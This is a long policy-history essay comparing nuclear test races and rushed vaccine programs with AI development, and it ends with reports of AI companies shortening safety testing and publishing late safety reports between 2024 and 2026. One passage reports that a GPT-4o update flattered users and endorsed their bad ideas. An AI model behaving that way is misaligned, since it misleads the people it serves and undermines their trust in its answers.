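Britain met its deadline without the piles. The fire destroyed one, and the authorities soon closed the other as too unsafe to run. Britain still successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the fire, and completed its tests before a moratorium began on October 31, 1958. The piles may already have made the material these tests needed, so the tritium work may still have been useful. But since Britain could finish without either reactor, it could probably have shut one down for a few weeks in the summer of 1957 to install better instruments.

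Precautions also slipped at the test site. During the early tests, the British moved the islanders offshore or onto naval vessels. They stopped doing this for the last tests on Christmas Island in 1958, according to *Grappling with the Bomb*, a history of the program. The approaching moratorium may have been a reason, or they may have stopped simply for convenience.

Britain had more to lose from an early ban than the United States or the Soviet Union, which already had hydrogen bombs and would keep them. Rivals rebuilding their AI programs could face a similar deadline if they began negotiating a second agreement before they had finished. Under terms like those of MIRI's draft treaty, a country that completed a training run the day before the agreement took effect could keep the model, while one that needed another month would have to stop. The country that was behind would have a strong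 reason to put off any safety test that might delay it, unless the agreement let countries keep only models that existed before the talks began.

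## The nuclear test moratorium and its collapse, 1958–1963

The halt that Britain had hurried to beat began on October 31, 1958. After two last Soviet tests in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union exploded no nuclear weapons for almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the two countries tested more weapons than in any other year. This is the closest case to a reconstitution race, though an imperfect one, because both sides kept their bombs and went on designing new ones during the halt. They had also raced before the halt, so the two races can be compared.

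### Castle Bravo and the first race

The best-known accident of the first race was Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel was a compound of heavy hydrogen and lithium. The designers counted on neutrons to turn the lithium-6 in it into tritium, as in the Windscale cartridges. They assumed that the rest of the lithium, about 60%, would do almost nothing because it was lithium-7, but the explosion's fast neutrons split that too, producing more tritium and more neutrons.

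The wind forecast worsened overnight, and the task force went ahead anyway. Radioactive coral dust fell on Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles to the east. In 1946 the Navy had moved Rongelap's people away before testing bombs with less than a five-hundredth of Bravo's power, but this time they were still at home. They received around 175 rem, about a third of the dose that killed Harry Daghlian, before a ship evacuated them two days later. Many of the children later developed thyroid growths. The dust also reached the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat outside the area the Americans had told ships to avoid. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

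The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and the Americans were rushing to build a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. The rush may explain why nobody had checked the assumption about lithium-7, but it hardly explains why they left the islanders where they were, since moving fewer than 100 people would have taken a few days.

Testing sped up as a halt came closer. The three countries exploded 55 devices in 1957 and 116 in 1958.

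### Thirty-four months without a test

The moratorium had no signed text and no inspectors. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from October 31 while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the talks but not to a halt, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) by William Ogle, a physicist who ran tests for Los Alamos. On December 29, 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first, and that research and laboratory experiments on weapons would continue.

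The negotiators in Geneva had met 300 times by April 1961. The Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year on its territory, while the West wanted 20 and later came down to 12. Moscow also wanted the inspections run by a three-member board on which it had a veto. France, which had not joined the halt, tested its fourth bomb in the Sahara that April, and the Soviet ambassador warned that more French tests might force his country to resume testing.

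Pressure to test was building on both sides (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to resume since February, and a Gallup poll in July found the public more than two to one in favor. President Kennedy asked a panel of scientists whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret. They told him that it could be, that there was no evidence either way, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to test. In August, East Germany closed the border in Berlin.

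By then the Americans had lost much of their ability to test. Weapons specialists had begun leaving for other fields, according to Time's *The Atom*, and Ogle had moved to a nuclear rocket program. In early 1960 the Pentagon decided that staying ready to test in the Pacific within 12 months was no longer worth the money. The military task force for Pacific tests closed on June 30, 1961, two months before the country needed it.

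Washington could have prepared more, but visible preparations would have looked like bad faith. General Austin Betts, who oversaw weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, approved only quiet steps in 1961. He postponed drilling vertical test holes because he saw no discreet way to do it. Crews dug tunnels in Nevada, partly labeled as research on detecting underground explosions. Los Alamos needed holes more, and Ogle regrets that the money went to tunnels. Nobody had ordered enough of the cable that carries measurements out of an explosion, and deliveries were running one to four months late.

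### Safety problems that appeared during the halt

A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which squeezes the uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. If a bomber crashes, that explosive may go off at one point. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if this produces no significant nuclear yield. In early weapons, crews could keep the nuclear material apart from the explosive until they needed the bomb. The compact designs of the late 1950s made this difficult or impossible. Computers were too crude to calculate what an accident would do, so only a nuclear test could show whether a weapon was one-point safe.

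In June 1959, eight months into the halt, two Los Alamos designers reported that the danger depended heavily on where the explosive was set off. Earlier tests had not always tried the worst place. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) reports that four weapons that had entered service in 1958 therefore might not have been safe. One was the B28 hydrogen bomb, and the Air Force suspended its B28 missions in Europe at a time of high tension.

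Los Alamos proposed investigating without a real nuclear explosion. Its scientists would take a weapon's explosive charge, with too little fissile material for a chain reaction, and detonate the charge at a single point, underground. They would repeat the experiment with slightly more material each time, until neutrons began to multiply but the reaction still died out. From the results they could work out how the full weapon would behave.

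Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that the president understand exactly what the experiments were. Eisenhower approved them on the understanding that none would release more energy than a pound of high explosive. The first took place on January 12, 1960, and eight more followed within a month. The laboratory conducted 35 in all. The largest released as much energy as 0.4 pounds of explosive, and the early series released no more than about a hundredth of a pound's worth.

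The experiments showed which designs were dangerous, but whether they could be fixed depended partly on luck. Los Alamos happened to have fully tested a safer version of the B28 before the halt, so the Air Force could modify its bombs. When a B-52 carrying B28s crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, high explosive detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely without the modification. For another weapon, the scientists could specify a safe design but could not test whether it would work, so the military had to wait for it until after testing resumed.

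The government kept these experiments secret, and their existence became widely known only through a 1976 memoir by Eisenhower's science adviser. The experiments were of almost no use for improving new weapons. But if Soviet intelligence had learned that Los Alamos was setting off plutonium underground during a test halt, it would have had trouble telling safety work from cheating.

The Livermore laboratory had not managed to make the W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, one-point safe by October 1958, and the moratorium prevented the tests needed for a better design. Livermore instead added a mechanical safety device, by most accounts a neutron-absorbing wire in the core that a motor would pull out when the warhead armed. Such devices had worked in other weapons, but in the W47 corrosion gradually jammed the mechanism, and a large and growing share of the warheads would have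 been duds, according to Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*. Livermore eventually replaced the part of the warhead that needed the device and confirmed the new design with a nuclear test. More tests in 1959 might not have revealed the corrosion, which took time to develop, but they would probably have produced a design that did not need the device.

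A safety improvement also made the W52, a warhead for an Army missile, fail. After two accidents with high explosive killed six people at Los Alamos in 1959, the laboratory switched the W52 to a less sensitive explosive. Its scientists were so confident in their calculations that they did not test the change in late 1961, even though they could have. The warhead entered service in April 1962. When they finally tested it, it gave only a fraction of its expected yield. They had a working design within three months.

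The United States added seven new weapon designs to its arsenal during the halt. After it ended, the laboratories needed nuclear tests to make at least six designs one-point safe, including the W47. The halt had prolonged a danger to the crews who handled these weapons and to people living near air bases, and the return to testing reduced it.

All this evidence comes from the weapons laboratories, which were arguing against a test ban in 1987. Their critics replied that most of the faulty weapons had never been thoroughly tested. Miller and colleagues answer that no weapon is ever thoroughly tested. But the United States stopped testing again in 1992, and for decades afterward the laboratories certified its weapons using far better computers and large nonnuclear experiments. The 1958 halt did more harm to safety, partly because it came just as designs were changing and nobody had prepared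 for it.

### The Soviet return and the American reply

On August 28, 1961, Soviet radio warned aircraft to keep out of an area over Siberia. Two days later Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and on September 1 it exploded the first bomb. The American government counted 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days, while later Russian lists give 59 for the whole of 1961. American officials concluded that the Soviets had been preparing throughout the Geneva talks. The Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov later recalled that Khrushchev had told his scientists in July to get ready to test that autumn. Both accounts can be true, since a country that had kept its test sites in working order would not have needed long to prepare.

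The largest bomb, tested on October 30, yielded about 50 megatons according to the Russian figure. Its designers finished it in about four months. The full design would have yielded 100 megatons, but they replaced its outer uranium with lead, which halved the yield and removed most of the fallout. They accepted this large cut in performance to limit the harm, even though they were working in a crash program with a political deadline.

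Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5. Betts wanted one by mid-month and told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than what they measured. Bradbury replied that his senior staff unanimously thought the procedure "appears insane." In Nevada a machine cut an essential cable, and the crew took supplies from other projects. The first American test went off on September 15, in a Livermore tunnel. Los Alamos had been ready days earlier, but Kennedy didn't want two tests on the same day.

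Officials did not drop their precautions to meet this schedule. The test manager had to make sure, as far as anyone could predict, that each explosion stayed underground. Los Alamos used a simple rule for the depth:

depth in feet = 475 × the cube root of the yield in kilotons

A one-kiloton test therefore needed 475 feet of rock above it, and an eight-kiloton test needed 950. When Washington suggested a larger test in an existing tunnel, Ogle pointed out that the site had 300 feet less rock above it than a slightly less strict version of the rule required. Another official told Betts that one or two open-air tests could take place quickly in Nevada because people in the area wouldn't object much. Kennedy kept the first American tests after the moratorium underground.

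The rule did not prevent a tunnel test called Des Moines from leaking about 11 million curies in June 1962, the largest release from any American underground test. Ogle's editors write that the laboratories had done little during the halt to learn how to test underground, and had problems with the method for some time. These problems were a clear consequence of resuming tests with an immature technique. Still, a bomb exploded in the open air releases all its radioactivity, so even leaky tunnel tests were cleaner than most tests of the 1950s.

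### Four failed missiles and a damaged radiation belt

The Pacific sites took much longer to restore. Operation Dominic, the American atmospheric test series, began on April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Aircraft dropped 24 bombs near Christmas Island, high enough that the island and its neighbors received no appreciable fallout. Kennedy wanted the operation finished by the end of June, but it lasted until early November, mainly because of the high-altitude tests at Johnston Island, southwest of Hawaii.

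The larger of these tests used Thor missiles, while two smaller ones, both successful, flew on other rockets. The Air Force said it had "scraped the bottom of the barrel" to find four Thors, with two more as spares. Engineers loaded them with pods of instruments, which the missile had not been designed to carry. Ogle's account gives these results for the Thor launches with a live nuclear warhead:

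| 1962 | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Bluegill | Radar lost the missile, and controllers destroyed it |
| June 19 | Starfish | Missile broke up after 59 seconds, and debris fell on the island |
| July 8 | Starfish Prime | Success |
| July 25 | Bluegill, second try | Missile caught fire on the launch pad, and the range safety officer destroyed it |
| October 15 | Bluegill, third try | Guidance failed, and controllers destroyed it |
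| October 26 | Bluegill, fourth try | Success |
| November 1 | Kingfish | Success |

Four of the seven Thor launches failed, and none of the failures caused a nuclear explosion. Blowing up a warhead to get rid of it risks a nuclear explosion unless the weapon is one-point safe, so the tests relied on the kind of safety work that had worried Los Alamos during the halt. Even without a nuclear explosion, destroying a warhead this way scatters plutonium. The July fire seriously contaminated the launch pad, and Ogle describes a repair plan of about eight weeks, two of them for cleaning and decontamination. The government was still dealing with plutonium in the island's soil some 40 years later.

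Haste contributed to this record. The June 19 missile failed because the dummy warheads it carried as test objects disturbed the exhaust flow and drew hot gas back against the missile's tail. A trial flight with the same load might have revealed the problem. After high winds stopped a launch in early July, the contractor adopted looser wind limits that would have allowed it.

Other safety checks held, even when they meant losing a missile or moving a test. Controllers destroyed the first Bluegill missile, which may well have been on course, because they could no longer be sure where it would explode and there were ships below. They then spent two weeks setting up several independent ways of tracking the next one. For Kingfish, military scientists wanted an explosion that people in Hawaii might have seen directly, risking retinal burns. Ogle refused, and the planners moved it farther away.

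Starfish Prime exploded with a force of 1.4 megatons about 400 kilometers up. It put out streetlights in Honolulu, some 1,400 kilometers away. Electrons from the blast also filled part of the Van Allen belts, the zones where the Earth's magnetic field traps charged particles, and damaged satellites' solar cells and electronics. At least six satellites failed, including Britain's first, Ariel 1, at a time when only a couple of dozen were in orbit. Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after Starfish Prime, broke down within months, though Soviet high-altitude tests that autumn added to the radiation.

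Scientists had warned of this danger. Conrad Longmire, a Los Alamos physicist, answered in May that any effect on the inner belt would be minor, "if detectable at all." That month Kennedy's advisers reviewed Urraca, a test planned for much greater altitude. They kept it on the schedule, apparently because one of them argued that the president would not want to seem to give in to pressure from British scientists.

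After Starfish Prime, Kennedy canceled Urraca, partly to protect satellites, and postponed all further high-altitude tests until the astronaut Walter Schirra had returned from orbit in October. The error about the radiation belt resembles the lithium-7 error at Bravo. In both cases, experts were confident about a quantity nobody had measured, and a longer schedule might not have made them doubt it.

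### The standby force of 1963

In August 1963 the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. The Joint Chiefs would support it only with four safeguards. Safeguard C required the United States to stay ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the treaty failed.

At first the government took this seriously. The Air Force modified several large jets as flying laboratories and set aside B-52s to drop test bombs and a fleet of aircraft to sample the resulting clouds. A special wing in New Mexico maintained the aircraft, and laboratory staff who had worked on Dominic took part in realistic exercises. A 1968 plan listed tests that could start two months after an order and others that would take up to two years.

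The cost of staying ready to resume atmospheric tests was hard to justify as they looked less likely every year. In October 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon cut the funding and accepted that resuming would take longer. For practical purposes the program ended in 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard. In 1984 officials were still signing agreements to keep Johnston Island available, but few people with experience of atmospheric tests remained.

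Kennedy said in early 1962 that top scientists in a free society would not keep concentrating on an experiment that might never take place. The contrast between Nevada and the Pacific in 1961 supports him. Nevada recovered within two weeks because its staff had stayed busy with related projects, such as rocket reactors and research on detecting explosions. In the Pacific, where there was little such work, people and equipment scattered. If governments wanted a standby force for AI safety, they would probably have to give it useful work in the meantime.

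### Was the second race more dangerous?

It was more dangerous for the world as a whole, at least while it lasted, but probably less dangerous for people near the test sites. The yield figures below follow estimates by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation.

| American, Soviet and British tests | 1945–1958 | September 1961–December 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of explosions | about 300 | about 245 |
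| Explosions per month | about 2 | about 15 |
| Yield in the open air | about 150 megatons | about 260 megatons |
| Part of that yield from fission | about 80 megatons | about 90 megatons |

Fission produces most of the long-lived fallout, so the last row matters more for health than the one above it. In 16 months the three countries released slightly more long-lived fallout than in the previous 13 years. Radiation from fallout peaked in 1963, when the average dose worldwide was about 0.11 millisieverts, or around 5% of the natural background. The risk to each person was small, but about three billion people were exposed.

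Comparing testing after the moratorium with all testing before it exaggerates the effect of the halt, because testing was already growing fast. In 1958 alone the three countries released about 57 megatons in the open air. At that rate, they would have released about 240 megatons between November 1958 and the end of 1962. They actually released about 260, with a halt of almost three years followed by a rush. On this measure, the moratorium barely changed the total and mainly packed the testing into a shorter time. The estimate is rough, since 1958 was unusually busy as the countries hurried to finish tests before the halt, but testing might equally have kept growing without one.

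The heaviest local fallout exposures came before the moratorium. The worst fallout on villages near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan came from explosions between 1949 and 1956, and no test in 1961–62 is known to have harmed bystanders as Bravo did. American testers had learned from Bravo to explode large bombs high in the air and to keep people well away, and they kept these precautions after the halt despite the pressure of the resumed race.

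The second race, however, involved dangers that had hardly existed in the first. The Americans launched live warheads on Thor missiles, and more than half of those launches failed. In the last ten days of October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, both countries set off nuclear explosions at high altitude. Neither mistook the other's explosions for an attack, but the crisis made it dangerous to rely on that.

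It is hard to say how much of the difference the halt caused. Bombs were bigger by 1961, and missiles could carry them to new places, so uninterrupted testing would also have reached the upper atmosphere. The Berlin crisis gave Khrushchev a reason, largely unrelated to the moratorium, to frighten the West. Soviet accident records are much thinner than American ones, so the apparent lack of local disasters in 1961–62 may partly reflect what Moscow chose to record.

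The United States had not prepared to resume testing as the Soviet Union had, so the Americans spent the first months relearning skills they had in 1958. The resulting damage was mostly delays, failed launches and leaking tunnels. It might have been worse if either side had believed that whoever finished first would win outright. Each already had enough weapons to destroy the other, and Kennedy could wait almost eight months before testing in the atmosphere and could cancel a test his own scientists wanted.

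## Vaccines made in a hurry, 1976 and 2020

In the weapons programs, haste almost always came with secrecy, so it is hard to separate the damage done by each. Governments have also run crash programs for vaccines, mostly in public. In 2020 the United States had Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the first reports of the disease, without skipping the large trial that mattered most for safety. In 1976 it vaccinated about 45 million people against a flu pandemic that never came, and several hundred of those vaccinated developed a paralyzing illness.

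### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

Developers normally test a vaccine on people in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, and phase 2 a few hundred at most. In phase 3, thousands of people get either the vaccine or a placebo, which shows whether the vaccine prevents disease and reveals less common side effects. Companies usually finish one phase before paying for the next. Two of them told GAO, Congress's auditing agency, that they do this partly to limit their financial risk (*Operation Warp Speed*, 2021). So some of the usual delay protects investors rather than patients, and a government can remove that delay by paying.

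The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. It paid companies to make doses on an industrial scale while trials were still running, knowing it might have to discard them. According to *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, an HHS fact sheet, making doses early raised the financial risk but not the risk from the product. The trial phases also overlapped. Every company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1, though each had first reviewed early safety and antibody results from a small group. One company reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks instead of the usual six months. Moderna went from its first volunteer to the start of phase 3 in 19 weeks.

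The program also spread its money over six vaccines that used three technologies. The sums below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021).

| Developer | US commitment by March 2021 | Start of large US trial | First US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $6.0 billion | July 27, 2020 | December 11, 2020 |
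| Moderna | $5.9 billion | July 27, 2020 | December 18, 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.5 billion | September 2020 | February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | December 2020 | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | $1.2 billion | August 2020 | never |
| Sanofi and GSK | $2.1 billion | 2021 | never |

The commitments in the table total about $18 billion, and purchase orders eventually reached $29.2 billion, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*. About $3.3 billion of the commitments went to two vaccines that the United States never authorized, although it gave AstraZeneca doses to other countries. Such waste is normal when several vaccines are developed in parallel.

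Some of the changes were safety shortcuts, though mild ones. At least half of the companies began phase 1 before completing certain animal studies. They ran these studies alongside the human trials or relied on results from earlier vaccines built the same way. One company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and accepted that people might get more vaccine than they needed. The missing animal studies mainly put the small number of first volunteers at risk.

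The efficacy trials were at least as large as in normal times. Pfizer's had 43,548 participants. In the main analysis, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size caught Covid-19, an efficacy of 95% (*Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* has the full figures). Moderna's trial had about 30,000 participants and found an efficacy of 94%. The pandemic made these trials faster, because a trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill, and in the autumn of 2020 that happened quickly.

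### Two months of follow-up

Side effects don't appear any faster during a pandemic. By September 2020 it was clear that the companies might know whether their vaccines worked before they knew much about safety. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on November 3. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a vaccine may be used in the United States, planned to require that at least half of the vaccinated participants be two months past their last dose before a company could expect emergency authorization.

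Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the FDA's senior vaccine officials, explained the two-month figure in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harmful reactions that a vaccine might plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and examine them. Protection that comes only from the first wave of antibodies might also start to fade in the second month. The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data for a full license, so it was shortening a check. But it knew from decades of vaccination when harm would probably appear, and it cut the part of the wait least likely to reveal anything. Nobody has comparable records of how long an AI model's faults take to appear.

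The rule made an authorization before the election practically impossible. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart, so even the first volunteers in its large trial would not be two months past their second dose until late October. On October 5 a senior official confirmed that the White House had blocked the guidance because it saw "no clinical or medical reason" for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House nixes tougher FDA guidelines on vaccine approval* (2020). The next day the FDA quietly published the same standard in an appendix to another document, and the White House cleared the guidance as well. KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block* reports that the reversal surprised top FDA officials and came a day after the New York Times had revealed the block. Trump called the rules a "political hit job," according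 to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020).

The guidance was not formally binding, but a company needed the FDA's authorization to distribute its vaccine. Dyer reported in *Covid-19* that on September 8 the heads of nine of the companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, had also publicly promised to seek approval only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. If a company had broken this promise, the public would have known, because an application for authorization could hardly stay secret.

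Around the same time, AstraZeneca stopped its trials because a British participant had developed a serious neurological illness. Britain let the company resume within a week, but the FDA kept the American trial on hold until October 23. This check delayed a leading candidate in a crash program by about seven weeks, even though HHS had hoped for AstraZeneca's first doses as early as October.

The two-month rule delayed the winner much less. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on November 9 and applied for authorization on November 20. Without the rule, Pfizer might have looked at its data a few weeks earlier, as originally planned. Covid-19 was killing well over a thousand Americans a day, so even a short wait probably led to more deaths, though only a few million doses were ready at first. Others thought the rule was too lax. At a meeting of the FDA's outside advisers on October 22,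 one member asked whether two months wasn't "a little short," pointing out that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended three (RAPS's *FDA's COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions*). The advisers broadly agreed that the FDA should at least not lower the standard.

Even six months would not have revealed the rarest side effects. If a vaccine harms one person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 22,000 people will have no cases about 80% of the time. After the authorizations, doctors discovered that Pfizer's vaccine caused about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses. In April 2021 the government paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after finding six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million people. A crash program can release a product with faults this rare and still limit the harm if someone is counting the cases and can stop the rollout.

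### Sputnik V

Russia registered its vaccine on August 11, 2020, when the developers had tested it on 76 people and had not yet begun the large trial. President Putin announced that it was the first registered Covid-19 vaccine in the world. Its name, Sputnik V, recalled the satellite that the Soviet Union had put into space before the Americans launched one. The large trial started in September, and mass vaccination started in December, before the developers had published the trial's results.

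The vaccine turned out to work well. Interim results in *The Lancet* in February 2021 put its efficacy at 91.6%, based on 16 cases among about 15,000 vaccinated people and 62 among about 5,000 who got a placebo. Outside scientists found inconsistencies in the numbers and could not get the raw data. But Hungary, which used several vaccines in early 2021, found Sputnik V about 86% effective against infection, in the same range as Pfizer's and Moderna's.

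The good result doesn't show that the decision was sound. CureVac, a German company, had a vaccine based on the same technology as Pfizer's, and its early results also looked promising. The vaccine was only 48% effective in its large trial in 2021. A government that had registered it after phase 1 would have given millions of people a poor vaccine and perhaps kept them from a better one.

Russia also gained little from being first. The European Union's regulator never finished its review of Sputnik V, and the WHO never put it on its emergency list. Slovakia's regulator reported that the doses it received did not match those described in *The Lancet*. In an early 2021 poll by the independent Levada Center, 62% of Russians said they did not want the vaccine. Part of the reason was that many Russians already distrusted official medicine, but the early registration can't have reassured them.

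### The pandemic that never came

In January 1976 a flu virus that normally infects pigs spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It infected up to 500 men, made 13 ill and killed one. It resembled the 1918 flu virus, which had killed about half a million Americans. By March nobody had found it spreading among people anywhere else.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for the health secretary, reconstructs how the government reacted. On March 10 a panel of experts advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these numbers. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo in which he called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and demanded a decision within two weeks, because the vaccine makers would need new supplies of eggs to grow the virus. On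 March 15 the health secretary at the time told the White House budget office that the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

One panel member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence should make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile because they feared stored vaccine would come too late. Immunity takes two weeks to develop, and flu can cross a country by air in days. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher who also advised the government, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. His argument is serious, but it doesn't explain why the government had to commit to using the vaccine when it decided to make it. By October, when vaccination began, the Southern Hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak.

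The 1976 swine flu program tested its vaccine in the largest trials yet held for a flu vaccine, which showed that one dose did not protect children. The program was delayed because insurers would not cover the manufacturers, who refused to release any vaccine until the government agreed to take over injury claims. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, think this convinced the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

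Clinics vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The CDC's unusually thorough system for tracking side effects detected cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Vaccinated people were about 11 times as likely as others to develop it, and around one in 105,000 did. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* later put the increase at about ten cases per million. Either figure implies roughly 400 extra cases. The risk of death was about one in two million, which implies some 20 deaths. The government stopped the program on December 16, and it never resumed on that scale.

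In a real pandemic, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed this harm. Sencer and Millar still think it better to overreact when lives are at stake, though they concede that the decision to start vaccinating is open to serious question. The side effect was too rare for the trials to find, but a pause between making the vaccine and using it would have prevented nearly all the harm. A government that rebuilt AI could likewise train a model without committing to use it. This would help only if it kept the finished model unused and well guarded, which a hurried government might not do.

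### Why the check survived in 2020

The FDA's power to refuse authorization mattered a great deal, but it was not enough alone. By law that power belongs to the health secretary, who delegates it to the agency, so the administration could have overruled the FDA. The agency had also given way to pressure in August 2020, when it authorized blood plasma from recovered patients without a proper randomized trial. Its commissioner exaggerated the benefits at an event with Trump and apologized a day later, and large trials eventually found that plasma did little for most hospital patients. The pressure was similar in October, but this time large trials were under way, the standard was precise and newspapers were following the dispute.

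The trials also produced a result that was hard to dispute: 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Nobody could easily have biased that count, because neither the participants nor the staff who assessed them knew who had received the vaccine. AI evaluators have no comparable measure of a model's safety, so an impatient official would find a worrying result much easier to dispute.

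Liability probably mattered less than one might expect. *Legal Landscape* (2010) explains that since 1976 Congress has combined legal protection for vaccine makers with compensation for people their products injure. In 2020 the Covid-19 vaccine makers kept their promise even though they were immune from nearly all lawsuits over injuries, but they still had reputations and other products to protect.

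They also needed the public's trust, because a vaccine is useless if people refuse it. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, while political pressure was growing, then recovered to 60% by November. A safety shortcut would have damaged the program's goal, as leaving out DuPont's extra fuel tubes would have at Hanford.

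A secret state program to rebuild AI would have plenty of money for parallel work but lack most of these protections. Its evaluators would probably answer to the officials who had set the deadline, and if someone overruled them, no newspaper would report it. Nobody outside could sue the program or refuse its product. It might still test whether the model obeys orders, because its own users would care about that, but neglect tests for dangers that fall mainly on outsiders.

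The companies of 2020 also had much less to fear from coming second. Moderna got its authorization a week after Pfizer and still sold hundreds of millions of doses, and neither company regarded the other's success as a disaster. In the race models' terms, enmity was low and the winner did not take everything. Two governments that each expected to be at the mercy of whoever finished first would find it much harder to accept a hold of seven weeks, or even eleven days.

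## What AI developers have cut under competition, 2024–2026

AI companies already compete hard even though no treaty has collapsed, so their conduct is the baseline for judging a crash program after a collapse. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, whose staff have talked to reporters, and Anthropic, which publishes each revision of its safety policy. Both companies have cut safety work or loosened promises under pressure, but they have also held back models to their own disadvantage.

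### Less time for testing

In the spring of 2024, GPT-4o gave OpenAI its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, a procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Washington Post, whose report the Sun Journal reprinted.

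OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team said that a week was enough to finish the tests but conceded that it was not the best way to do them. His team had rehearsed for weeks and had booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already examined. This was a sensible precaution, because the company could have kept its launch date even after a bad result. But the advisers who had to interpret the results also had little time.

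GPT-4o came out on May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests rivalry, although the Post's sources did not give that as the reason.

A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one current tester called this "reckless" and that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations faster.

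Both sides may be right. Automation speeds up tests for known dangers, but finding unfamiliar ones still takes time. The comparison with GPT-4 also makes the cut look somewhat larger than it was, because GPT-4's testers had to work out what to look for.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a company can overlook a warning. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but trials with users looked good, and the company had no test for flattery. OpenAI later said that launching the update had been the wrong call.

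### Late safety reports

Developers describe a model's tests and known risks in a system card or model card. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) appeared almost three months after the model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists two more products, Deep Research and GPT-4.1, that OpenAI launched in early 2025 before publishing a safety report. Google and xAI were also late with safety reports that year.

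| Model or product | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | late February 2025 | about 3 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | mid-April 2025 | about 3 weeks |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | no separate card | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | late August 2025 | about 6 weeks |
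| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | none |

Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still an experimental release and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need its own system card. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but the company published no results at launch. When a report comes late, outsiders can't check the tests while people are already using the model, though the delay doesn't prove that the company skipped them.

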